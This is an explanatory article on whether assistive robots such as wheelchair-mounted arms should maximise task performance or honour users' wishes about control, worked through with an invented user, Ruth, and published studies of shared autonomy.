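# Should an assistive system optimise task performance or the user's wishes about control?

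## Assistive systems and the two things they can be built to maximise

An assistive system is a machine or program that helps a person carry out a task or make a decision that remains the person's own. Examples include robotic arms on wheelchairs, powered exoskeletons, wheelchairs that steer around obstacles, software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, and AI agents that book a trip. The person and the system both contribute to the outcome, so someone has to decide how much each does. Engineers have mostly looked for the split that gets the task done best. Some users would rather do more themselves, even if the result is slower or less neat.

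### Drinking from a cup

Ruth, an invented user, has a spinal cord injury high in her neck. She can move one arm well enough to push a joystick, but not to lift a cup. Her wheelchair carries the Jaco, a real robotic arm with six linked segments, a gripper and a reach of 90 centimetres. Its maker, Kinova, describes the controls in the *Jaco Assistive robot user guide* (2023).

The gripper can move in three directions, turn in three ways, and open and close its fingers, which makes seven movements to control. A joystick tilts along two axes. The standard model also twists, but Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* that many users lack the hand function for that. So Ruth's stick controls two movements at a time, and she presses a button to change which two. Engineers call each set of movements a mode, and a change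 between sets a mode switch.

To drink, Ruth slides the gripper across until it is near the cup. She switches mode to lower it, switches back to push the open fingers around the cup, then switches again to close the fingers, again to lift the cup, and again to bring it towards her face. This takes at least five mode switches, even if she misjudges nothing. Campeau-Lecours, Maheu and colleagues, most of whom worked for Kinova, report in *JACO Assistive Robotic Device* (2016) that most Jaco users drink through a straw. If Ruth prefers to drink from the rim, she can turn on a drinking mode, in which the wrist rotates around the rim of an imaginary glass instead of around the middle of the gripper.

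For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used the arm at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult, and they often gave up on tasks such as eating and left them to a caregiver. The researchers also timed six able-bodied people using a similar arm to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took up 17.4% of the time.

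Mode switching is still the standard method, though engineers have made it less laborious. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) redefined the directions in which the joystick moves the gripper and compared their scheme with the usual one on three kitchen tasks. Average time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds and mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4 per trial. Their 11 participants had no disabilities, so we can only guess how much someone like Ruth would gain.

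When Ruth steers every movement herself, she is using teleoperation, which means that the user controls the robot directly. The arm's software only works out which joints must turn to make the movement she chooses, such as moving the gripper left. At the other extreme is full autonomy, where she asks for the cup and the arm does the rest. If she can stop the arm and take over again, she has delegated the task, which means she has handed it over but kept the right to take it back.

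Shared autonomy lies between these extremes. Ruth's commands and the robot's own commands jointly determine what the arm does. For example, she might push the stick roughly towards the cup while the software corrects the angle of the gripper. The mixture is often described by the arbitration weight α, the share of the executed command that comes from the machine, where 0 is teleoperation and 1 is full autonomy. A review of the field, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), describes an arrangement in which the human supplies the intent and keeps final authority while the software handles stabilisation and obstacles. A designer can instead set α so high that Ruth's hand on the stick makes little difference.

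### Two proposals

Engineers usually judge such a system by its task performance, measured by whether the user completed the task, how long it took and how much effort it required. They count mode switches as an indirect measure of effort and use questionnaires to assess mental workload. Some researchers, such as Wang and colleagues, also ask participants how much in control they felt.

The first of the two proposals is to make task performance as high as possible. To build a system that does this, an engineer writes an objective function, a formula whose value the system tries to make as large as possible, or a cost function, whose value it tries to make small. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give an exact version for robots. Their robot starts without knowing which object the user wants, so it uses the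 joystick movements to estimate a probability p(g) for each possible goal g. Then, with the arm in position x and the user giving command u, it picks the action a that makes this sum smallest:

Σ p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here Q_g is the cost of taking action a now, plus the future cost if the goal is g and the robot acts as well as it can from then on. If Ruth might want either the cup or the plate next to it, the arm can begin with a movement that helps with both.

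This calculation includes Ruth's goal, which is the cup and not the plate, but the cost function that Javdani and colleagues used has no term for whether she would like to steer. Their robot does reduce its help close to the object, which leaves the user room to adjust the grip, but this results from the shape of the cost function and not from anyone's request.

The rival proposal is to follow the user's control preferences, which are wishes about how much of a task to do or decide personally, rather than about the result. Under this proposal, the designer finds out how much Ruth wants to do and gives her that, even if dividing the work differently would improve task performance.

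Let T(α) be the measured success of the task when the machine's share of control is α. The performance proposal sets α to α*, the value that maximises T. The preference proposal sets it to α_u, the value the user wants. The difference T(α*) − T(α_u) is the task success lost by following the user's wish. α is a crude summary of help, since Ruth might want to steer only the last ten centimetres, but it will do for now.

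Designers have to choose between performance and users' wishes only when users don't want the share of control that scores best. In a 2016 study by Gopinath and colleagues, some participants chose to keep more control even though this lowered their performance. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) use that study in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* as part of their case against what they describe as a working assumption behind many existing designs, that users will prefer more help if it improves the scores.

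### Three kinds of preference

"Do what the user wants" is ambiguous, because Ruth can have wishes about at least three different things.

She wants water rather than juice, and she wants to drink it without any spilling on her shirt. A system built for task performance can easily include these preferences about the result in its definition of success.

She also has preferences about the process. She may want the cup to approach slowly, or from the left where she can see it. She may also want to close the gripper herself. Only the last is a control preference, because it concerns her own share of the work. The arm could approach slowly without any input from her.

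Finally, Ruth may care whether she, her therapist, the manufacturer or the software decides how much help she gets. According to Kinova, a certified technician settles some of this on the real arm during installation by setting speed limits and no-go zones around the user's body. The wish to decide the level of help is also a control preference, but a user can have it without wanting to do things by hand. Ruth might be happy for the arm to fetch every drink and still insist on making that choice each time. The reverse is also possible, since another user might enjoy steering and not mind if a therapist sets the level of help.

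Two papers support this distinction. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that the final goals of physical tasks are often objective, but that users differ over how to reach them and value control over how a robot assists. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that doing a task is separate from deciding how it is done. They asked 21 young adults to imagine four household robots and rate each for sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling what happens through one's own actions. Their statistical model estimated that a robot acting by itself scored 0.87 points lower on a five-point scale than one the user steered, and that involving a third party, such as a remote operator, lowered the score by 2.00 points. A robot that did all the work the way the user had taught it therefore preserved most of the user's sense of agency, while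 one steered by a stranger reduced it far more. The participants rated descriptions and were a convenience sample from a university, so the survey is weak evidence about how Ruth would feel in her own kitchen.

### When the proposals agree, and when they conflict

Suppose the arm can bring Ruth the cup in 30 seconds on its own, and she needs 90 seconds to do it by joystick. (Ruth and these times are invented.) At nine in the evening she is tired and thirsty, and she wants the arm to do it. Under both proposals, the arm should act with full autonomy.

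Both objectives can also favour giving her more control. If there were a second cup on the table, with somebody else's coffee in it, and the software could not tell which one she wanted, her steering would improve the odds of a correct result. A designer who cared only about performance would then want her to steer too.

The next day Ruth has friends over for lunch and wants to lift the cup herself. The arm works as well as it did the night before and the cup is no heavier, so α* is unchanged, but α_u has dropped from 1 to near 0. Under the performance proposal the arm would still operate with full autonomy, whereas under the preference proposal it would let her take the extra minute to lift the cup herself.

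So far the score has been time, but that was a choice. Two recent projects tested people drinking with robotic help and scored it differently. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), the task is finished when the user drinks from the cup, even if half the water spills into the user's lap. In *A Tendon-Driven Wrist Abduction-Adduction Joint Improves Performance of a 5 DoF Upper Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), the researchers stood the drink in a collection container, photographed the container after each trial, and scored the trial as "spill" if they could see any liquid. Both measures are reasonable, but designers could end up with different robots depending on which one they tuned for.

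If the user of a Jaco arm holds down one button, the arm moves by itself to a stored "Home" position. This is an excellent way to move the arm if performance is measured in seconds and mode switches. But Kinova tells users never to do it while carrying liquid, because the wrist may rotate and spill the drink, so the same movement can perform badly once spills are also counted.

Comfort raises the same problem. Campeau-Lecours and colleagues report that the gripper's top speed can be anything from 4 to 20 centimetres a second, so a 40-centimetre trip to the mouth takes between two and ten seconds. The faster trip scores better on time, but Ruth may be uncomfortable with a cup approaching her face at that speed.

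Practice is harder to score because its value depends on how far ahead the designer looks. If steering today makes Ruth better at steering next month, a system that maximises today's performance may lower next month's. Whether practice helps in this way is an empirical question, and the early evidence on mode switching was not encouraging. In a study by Herlant and colleagues, able-bodied participants made more than 100 switches on average over half an hour without getting significantly faster at them, and one person who had used the arm for more than three years still found switching hard.

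The term "task performance" is more useful if it covers only success at the task, by a stated measure, and the wish for control is counted separately. If a designer added spills, comfort and practice to T, and then Ruth's wish to steer, the preferred arrangement could be defined as the best-performing one. But nobody could then ask how much task success is lost by granting her wish.

### When the user acts for someone else

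Ruth is both the user of her arm and the beneficiary of what it does. If she insists on steering and spills the water, she gets wet, although a caregiver may have to mop up. With diagnostic software, the doctor is the user and the patient is the beneficiary. If the doctor prefers to make diagnoses unaided and gets more of them wrong, the patients bear the harm.

Whether overriding a user is paternalism depends on whom it is meant to protect. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Taking the joystick away from Ruth to keep her dry would fit that definition. Requiring a doctor to consult the software for the patients' sake would not, because it restricts the doctor's choice to protect other people. An argument for letting Ruth have her way therefore does not automatically apply to the doctor.

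The same split appears at home. In some scenarios in the survey by Yang and colleagues, the robot acted for a relative, such as by making a snack for a child with allergies. Participants leaned more strongly towards robots that kept them in control in high-risk cases like this one. A parent may prefer this because they believe the robot is more likely to make a dangerous mistake. That would be a wish about the result rather than about control, and good evidence that the robot was safer should change it. A parent who still wanted to make the snack after seeing that evidence would be choosing control itself, at added risk to the child.

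The cup example leaves several questions open for a designer choosing between the two proposals. How do machines and users divide control in practice, and does the method of dividing it affect what users want? How often do people with disabilities, as opposed to student volunteers, accept worse performance to keep control, and how much worse? Do they value control for itself, or because they distrust the machine? Can a system find out what a user wants when that changes from one meal to the next? Do people feel the same way about decisions as they do about movements, or about work they hand to an AI agent and never watch? When the user's choice is harmful or dangerous, who is entitled to overrule it?

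## How control is divided between user and machine

When Ruth pushes the joystick to the right under shared autonomy, the arm may not move exactly to the right. The software guesses what she is reaching for, works out how it would get there by itself, and combines its own command with hers. It repeats this for as long as she steers. Engineers call the most common version predict-then-blend. *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications*, a 2021 paper, divides it into two processes, estimating the user's intention and arbitrating between the user's commands and the robot's. Both affect how much Ruth's input influences the arm's movement.

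### One cycle, step by step

A cup and a plate are on Ruth's table, each 69 centimetres from the gripper. The cup is ahead and to the right, and the plate is ahead and to the left. A command is two numbers, the speed to the right and the speed forwards, with 1 as full speed. Ruth wants the cup and pushes the stick right, so her command is (1, 0).

The software has to guess her goal from that. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) describe a very simple method that picks whichever object is closest to where the user is steering. They call it "amnesic" because it ignores the route so far. Suppose that in another scene a user has moved the gripper 30 centimetres straight towards a plate that is still 30 centimetres away, and a cup now stands 20 centimetres off to the side. The amnesic method picks the cup because it is closer. But reaching the cup this way takes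 50 centimetres instead of the direct 36, while the route to the plate involves no detour. A predictor that takes the route so far into account gives each goal a probability that shrinks exponentially with the size of the detour, so it picks the plate.

Gopinath and colleagues used a different score. For every object the robot might be reaching for, their software computed a confidence c:

c = w₁ · (u_user · u_robot) + w₂ · e^(−d)

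The first bracket is a dot product, which is large when the user's command and the robot's own command point the same way. The second term grows as the distance d to the object shrinks. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the task. To reach the cup, the robot would choose (0.6, 0.8), and the dot product with Ruth's (1, 0) is 0.6. With d in metres, e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, so if both weights are 0.5, c = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. For the plate, the robot would choose (−0.6, 0.8), and the same sum is just below zero, which is treated as zero because confidence runs from 0 to 1. The cup has the higher confidence, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes the robot's command.

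Arbitration comes next. Dragan and Srinivasa call their scheme policy blending, and its usual form is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_user + α · u_robot

They show that different choices of α in this formula reproduce many older methods, such as using force fields to push a robot away from obstacles or letting the robot take over completely for the final grasp.

Gopinath and colleagues let α rise with confidence, according to three numbers:

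- α = 0 when c is below θ₁
- α = θ₃ · (c − θ₁) / (θ₂ − θ₁) when c is between θ₁ and θ₂
- α = θ₃ when c is above θ₂

θ₁ is the confidence at which help starts, θ₂ is the confidence at which it stops growing, and θ₃ is the most help the robot gives. If θ = (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), a confidence of 0.55 is halfway between the first two numbers, so α is half of 0.6, or 0.3. The blended command is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.88, 0.24). The gripper moves mostly right, as Ruth asked, and a little forward towards the cup. The software converts this velocity into joint movements, and the cycle starts again from the arm's new position.

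### What happens when the user asks for less

In the pilot study by Gopinath and colleagues, users tuned this rule between tasks by saying "more", "less", "little more" or "little less", which an operator translated into changes in θ. "Less" lowered θ₁ and θ₃ by 0.1 and raised θ₂ by 0.1. The researchers changed several values at once to make the difference easier to notice. If a user asked for more and then immediately for less, the researchers halved the step so that the setting would not swing back and forth.

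If Ruth says "less", her θ becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). At a confidence of 0.55, α falls to 0.25 and the output becomes (0.9, 0.2), a little closer to what her hand is doing. But lowering θ₁ also makes the help start earlier. Working the rule through at other levels of confidence gives an odd result:

| Confidence c | α at first | α after "less" | α after "little less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
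| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If Ruth asks for less help when confidence is between 0.2 and about 0.45, she gets slightly more. "Little less" uses half-sized steps and doesn't change θ₁, so it never increases help, and at a confidence of 0.55 it reduces help as much as "less" does. These differences are small, and users may never have noticed them. Still, a designer who wants to follow users' control preferences has to check that the setting works as its name implies at every level of confidence.

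### Why the measure of confidence matters

Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup when Ruth realises the coffee in it is somebody else's. She pulls the stick straight back at full speed, while the robot is still commanding full speed forward.

With the formula above, the dot product is now −1, so confidence and α both drop to zero and the arm backs away. (The real system would take a moment to respond, since its software averaged commands over 0.6 seconds.) But Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest a simpler measure, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 centimetres, c is 0.8 whichever way Ruth pushes, and under her original settings α is 0.6. The robot's 0.6 forwards outweighs her 0.4 backwards, so the arm keeps moving towards the coffee at a fifth of full speed.

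Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a user can always find a command that frees an arm stuck in one place, except in a contrived case where the robot cancels out every possible input. The proof doesn't rule out an arm that slowly moves the wrong way while its user tries to steer it back.

Another problem is that confidence usually rises as the gripper approaches an object, so the robot's share of control is largest at the end of the movement. If Ruth wants to steer only the last ten centimetres, this rule gives her the most control over the part she would happily hand over.

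Designers have tried tying α to other things. *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) reports that some systems base it on the difference between the user's command and the robot's, and proposes learning the arbitration instead of writing the rule by hand. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes from a user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

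Their 2012 experiment suggests why one rule may not suit everyone. Eight people steered a robot with body movements tracked by a camera system, trying to grasp the farther of two objects. The researchers varied how aggressive the help was, meaning how large α became for a given level of confidence. Participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but disagreed about it on easier ones.

Dragan and Srinivasa used this to explain two earlier results that seemed to conflict. You and Hauser had found that users preferred full autonomy for a complicated movement in simulation, while Kim and colleagues had found that users preferred manual control for grasping objects. Autonomy saved a lot of time in the first case and almost none in the second. On this reading, users care about performance and give up control when autonomy improves it enough. Eight participants are too few to establish how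 large that improvement must be.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Predict-then-blend may give Ruth no help at the start of a movement, when the software can't yet predict with confidence whether she wants the cup or the plate. Yet both objects are in front of her, so the arm could usefully move forward.

Hindsight optimisation deals with this by using the sum from the first section, which weights the cost of reaching each goal by the probability that the user wants it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) was the first paper to apply the method to shared autonomy. For Ruth, the best command for the cup is (0.6, 0.8) and the best for the plate is (−0.6, 0.8). If the two are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel and the average is (0, 0.8), straight ahead. Once her steering has raised the probability of the cup to 0.75, the average becomes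 (0.3, 0.8). (Averaging is a simplification. The software follows the slope of the expected cost, which gives nearly the same result while both objects are far away.) If the gripper were directly between the two objects, the commands would cancel completely and the robot would wait for her to choose.

Finding the optimal action would mean planning for everything the user might do next, which takes too much computation. The researchers therefore assume that the user's goal will become known one step later, and have the robot choose the action that looks best on that assumption. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. The researchers consider this an advantage, because users would probably find such movements frustrating.

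Their predictor learns only from the user's inputs and ignores movements that the robot added, which prevents a feedback loop. Otherwise, the robot could move towards the cup and then treat the gripper's position as evidence that the user wants the cup, so its confidence in that guess would keep rising.

The cost function penalises departures from the user's command by the square of the difference. This penalty is the same for every user, so the robot doesn't adjust for how much someone likes or dislikes steering.

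In one experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Everyone tried both hindsight optimisation and a predict-then-blend system modelled on Dragan and Srinivasa's. With hindsight optimisation, they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021).

On average, participants rated blending higher, although the researchers had also expected them to like hindsight optimisation more. On a seven-point scale for whether they would like to use the system, blending averaged 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. On another scale, from 1 (prefer blending) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Participants also reported feeling more in control with blending. Neither difference in preference was statistically significant, and with ten participants only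 a large difference could have been.

Users' preferences were also related to how they drove the robot. Some who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, though at least one of them still finished sooner with hindsight optimisation. Another participant had learned to work faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked the sense that it had a mind of its own. A third disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly after practice.

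The faster method wasn't clearly preferred, even among people who could tell it was faster. This only hints at the conflict between α* and α_u, since the participants were roboticists with no stated disability who used each system for a few minutes. The group later extended the method to people and robots working side by side, and reported less idle time and fewer collisions than with methods that predict first and then act.

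### When the robot disagrees about the goal

Hindsight optimisation assumes that the user has picked the right goal. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) that users can be wrong. Someone may choose a grip that will let the object slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one. This raises the question of whether the arm should go along with the user's choice.

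If a robot maximises task performance alone, how much control it gives the user depends on whether the user can physically stop it. Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a table, and the person insists on going left. If the robot pulls right with equal force, the table stays where it is, so the robot has to give way to finish the job. A user steering a robot arm with a joystick can't block it in this way, because only the robot's commands move the arm. If the robot has already identified the goal that scores best, the user's input also adds no useful information, so the robot will go to that goal and ignore the joystick.

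Javdani and colleagues define success as reaching the user's goal, so their robots use input from the control stick as evidence of what that goal is. If a designer defines success without reference to the user, this reason for using the input disappears.

Nikolaidis and colleagues took the user's wishes into account by penalising the robot for disagreement. The task was to clear two bottles from a table. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle first and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step in which it appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the user. If we ignore some discounting, the extra point for the better bottle outweighs the penalty for three steps of disagreement (0.96 points) but not for four (1.28 points).

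How long a disagreement will last depends on the person, so the robot also estimates the user's adaptability, which is the probability that a user who sees the robot heading for the other bottle will switch to it. The researchers write this probability as α, though it is unrelated to the arbitration weight, and allow it five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the robot starts by treating all five as equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. If the user then clearly sees where the robot is going and keeps pushing the other way, Bayes' rule cuts the average to 0.25. After enough refusals, the robot goes to the user's bottle. If the user follows the robot's lead, the estimate rises and the robot carries on to the better bottle.

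The researchers tested this on 51 people recruited locally. Each person chose a bottle, and the researchers then secretly made the other one "better". For one group, the robot always went for the better bottle. For another, it followed the user's choice, and for the rest, it used the adaptive method. Everyone did the task three times.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered to the better bottle on the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people with the obedient robot ever changed their minds. The adaptive robot therefore scored better than the obedient one, though worse than the fixed one. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.010), rating it 3.94 out of 5. Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots didn't differ significantly, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

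The researchers warned the adaptive and obedient groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, but they do not report warning the group whose robot never followed them. Surprise may therefore explain some of that group's lost trust, which weakens the comparison of trust between the groups.

The bottles were also a convenient case, because nobody had much reason to care which one went first. In the first section's terms, this was a weak preference about the result. A robot that gives way only to people who persist is harder to justify when the user is someone like Ruth. If her hand tires and she stops pushing against the arm, the software could treat her fatigue as agreement.

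### Where the user's choice can enter

The systems above adjust to users by inference, apart from the one that Gopinath and colleagues tuned by voice. A more direct approach is to give users a control for the amount of help. In *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, Jain and Argall designed a knob, a slider and two kinds of button after consulting an occupational therapist and a user with quadriplegia. Unlike the slider and buttons, the knob requires some use of the thumb and fingers. With the single-button version, the user presses once for more help and twice quickly for less.

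They proposed three things the control could set. It could change θ₂, so that the robot takes over earlier or later as its confidence grows. It could change θ₃, the maximum help. Or it could set α directly, whatever the robot's confidence. The last option is the easiest to understand and gives the user the most control, but it removes a safeguard. If Ruth sets α to 0.8 and the software mistakes the plate for the cup, four-fifths of the command will direct the arm to the plate, even if the software's confidence is low.

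Jain and Argall described designs and planned experiments but had no results from users. In 2025, Collier and colleagues built a version with a dial, which they describe as the first working system that lets a user set α directly at any point during a task. They built it mainly for research, to see how much help people choose when the choice is entirely theirs.

Users may benefit from seeing the rule that divides control, as well as from changing it. Luo, Zolotas and colleagues (2024), in *User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*, used a headset to display the arbitration parameters, which set how much the machine helps. People could edit them between attempts at a buzz-wire game, in which the player guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Over two weeks, being able to tune the parameters made participants more precise and fluent than teleoperation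 or ordinary shared control did.

A user can also choose which parts of a task to control. Gopinath and colleagues mention wheelchairs on which the user sets the speed while the software steers, and robot arms on which the user controls height while the software handles the other two directions. A single α can't describe these arrangements, because the user fully controls one movement and has no control over another. They might suit someone who cares about only one part of a task.

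The simplest option is a handover, in which α is either 0 or 1 and a button switches between them. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared this with continuous shared control on a simulated telepresence robot, which lets someone move and look around a distant place. In the handover version, the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button and took the joystick. The two methods produced similar workload, perceived control and navigation efficiency. If that holds for other devices, designers could often use a plain switch, which makes it obvious who is in charge. But driving a robot through a building only requires control of speed and direction, while Ruth's arm has seven movements to coordinate, so if she took over completely she would have to switch between modes again.

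Finally, a user can have a veto, which leaves the work to the machine but lets the person stop or redirect it. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, a 2016 study, describes some early brain-controlled arms for which the user selected an object on a screen by looking at it or by responding to flashes near it. The arm then completed the task automatically, and the user could not intervene. In the study's own system, the arm kept following the user's brain signals while the software helped, so the user could correct the arm when it went for the wrong object.

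## What users of robotic arms prefer, and what it costs them in performance

A dial or a takeover button lets Ruth choose how much of the work to do, but a designer still has to guess what she will choose. To find out what people prefer, some researchers have given different people different amounts of help and compared how satisfied they were. Others have let people adjust the help, or try several arrangements and name a favourite. Letting people choose is the better test of how much control they want, because someone who has used only one arrangement has nothing to compare it with.

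### Manual and automatic control in separate groups

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues describe an early trial, from 2010, in which ten people with spinal cord injuries in the neck used a robotic arm once a week for three weeks. They had to fetch six household objects, some from a shelf at countertop height and some from one near the floor. Most could not pick up any of the objects without the robot or another person's help.

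The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. The manual group moved and turned the gripper with separate commands, usually using a trackball and a large switch. The automatic group clicked on an object in the gripper's camera image, and the arm moved to the object and grasped it.

The automatic group worked faster and needed fewer clicks. At the end, everyone completed a version of the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale (PIADS), which asks how a device affects a person's competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Scores run from −3, the most harmful effect, to +3, the most helpful. These were the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

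| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
| Overall mean | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

Kim and colleagues had expected the faster group to be more satisfied. They concluded that users perceived manual operation as better, but these numbers are too weak to support that. The overall gap is 0.19 points, and they report no significance test for it. If each group had five people, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.32, so a difference of this size could easily come from which people were in each group. Self-esteem, which might be expected to reflect pride in doing things oneself, was higher in the automatic group. Most importantly, no participant tried both modes, so none could say which they preferred.

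The trial gives designers reason to doubt that saving users time and effort will necessarily please them more. Even the time saving is uncertain. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that by the end of the three weeks, automatic control still required significantly less effort, but manual control took about the same time because the manual group had improved so much with practice. That improvement is more encouraging than the result from Herlant and colleagues, whose participants did not get significantly faster at switching modes in half an hour.

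Later papers have overstated the finding. Dragan and Srinivasa treated it as a case of users preferring manual control when they tried to explain why people only sometimes give up control. Gopinath and colleagues cited the 2012 paper for the claim that robots often share control with their users partly because users prefer it. Neither use fits the trial, because each participant used only one mode and did not choose it.

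### Letting users set the help

In their 2016 study, Gopinath and colleagues let participants adjust how much help they got, using the spoken requests described in the previous section. Of the 17 participants, 13 had no injury and four were men with spinal cord injuries. After a practice run, each person steered a robotic arm into position to grasp a mug or a box. In another task, they brought a spoon to one of two bowls.

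Before each of their two tasks, the 17 participants drove the arm with no help and then with minimum, medium and maximum help. They then adjusted the setting until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. This produced 34 rounds of adjustment.

In 7 of those rounds, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 it required more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues concluded that people were not simply minimising time or effort, since they had already tried maximum help and could have kept it.

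The 7 slower rounds are weak evidence. The researchers timed only three trials at each setting, so one setting would often look slower by chance even if both were equally fast. A rough calculation suggests that it would look slower by a margin of one standard error in about a fifth to a quarter of comparisons, or six to nine of the 34 rounds. The 14 rounds with extra mode switches are harder to dismiss if the researchers applied the same margin to them, but it is unclear from the paper whether they did.

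The starting point may also have influenced people. On the first task, everyone began adjusting from medium help, so some may have stopped short of the maximum because they were already comfortable, not because they disliked more help. The wording of the requests also complicates the results, since asking for "less" could slightly increase the help when the software's confidence was low. The researchers did not report how many seconds people lost in the slower rounds, so T(α*) − T(α_u) is unknown.

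The participants found the help useful, rating it 5.9 out of 7. They gave similar ratings to their own contribution (5.5) and the system's (5.1).

When people readjusted the setting for their second task, the four injured men increased the help on average (p = 0.020), and they became faster and switched modes less. The uninjured participants reduced the help (p = 0.006), and their performance got worse. The clearest sign of people giving up performance for control therefore came from participants who did not need the arm.

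The reason is unclear. The uninjured participants may have become confident enough to want more of a challenge, while the injured men may have been tiring during a session of up to an hour and a half. Four men are also too few to represent everyone with a spinal cord injury. But a designer who tested the arm only on uninjured volunteers could easily have concluded that users want less help as they gain experience.

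Letting people choose their own settings may also have helped the injured men catch up. They were significantly slower than the uninjured participants with maximum help (p = 0.027), but the difference was no longer significant with the settings people chose (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the two groups' performance equivalent with the chosen settings, which is too strong, because a comparison with four people in one group could easily miss a real difference.

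### Ten minutes slower, and still the favourite

*Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a much clearer example of people preferring the slower method, in this case wheelchair users making popcorn. The ten participants were recruited at the National Veterans Wheelchair Games. All had some impairment of their arms or hands, and none had used a robotic arm before.

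After half an hour of joystick training, participants used the arm to fill a cup with popcorn kernels, pour them into a jug and put the lid on. On the first run, they drove the arm to roughly the right place with the joystick and touched a circle on a screen, and software then did the fine work. On the second, they did the whole task by joystick. On the third, they could steer or ask for help at any point, and a researcher simulated the software's help with a game controller.

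| | Software help | Joystick only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 328 seconds | 940 seconds |
| Average mode switches | 17 | 165 |
| Lid placed at the first attempt | 90% | 30% |
| Lid never placed | 0% | 20% |

(The paper's figures for the joystick run don't quite fit together. Its averages for the six separate steps add up to 1,074 seconds instead of 940. On either total, the joystick took about three times as long.)

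Participants also found the joystick significantly more mentally demanding. Yet seven chose it as their favourite method, and three chose help on request. Nobody chose the software mode from the first run, although it was almost two-thirds faster than the joystick and still gave them some control of the arm.

For the seven users who preferred the joystick, that choice meant spending an average of ten extra minutes on a task that could take five and a half. This is hard to reconcile with Dragan and Srinivasa's suggestion that people give up control once autonomy improves performance enough, because the improvement would have to be very large to persuade these users.

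However, the users stated their preferences after finishing the task, and they didn't have to spend another quarter of an hour doing it their favourite way, so their choice had no consequences for them. Someone who enjoyed steering the arm once at a sporting event might feel differently about making popcorn that way every week.

The order of the runs may also have affected the results. Everyone used the software before the joystick, partly because the researchers wanted the automatic movements to teach people the task and save time. Participants had therefore seen how the arm could do the task before they steered it themselves, which may have made manual control easier and more satisfying than it would have been at the start. Tiredness probably had the opposite effect, since one person was too exhausted to finish the joystick run and others may have been slower than when fresh. The researchers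 could have estimated these effects if half the participants had started with the joystick.

The participants were also far more able than most people who own such an arm. Styler and colleagues measured arm and hand function with a questionnaire on which 128 is the best possible score. The median was 83 in their sample and 5 among current owners, and only one participant scored below 60. Eight of the ten could drink from a cup without help. They were trying an interesting new machine, whereas Ruth has no other way to get a drink without calling someone. The Games also attract competitive and outgoing people, who may be keener than most to do things for themselves.

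Even the researchers' wording may have made a difference. They told participants that the software would "take over" when asked, and one person responded, "I'm not a coward." Styler and colleagues suspect that talk of help or takeover discourages some people from using a function they might otherwise find useful.

Still, seven of the ten asked for help during the third run. Since seven also named the joystick as their favourite, at least four did both. They wanted to drive, but also wanted help untangling the arm or pouring the kernels when they got stuck. A system that went only by their favourite method would not have given them that help.

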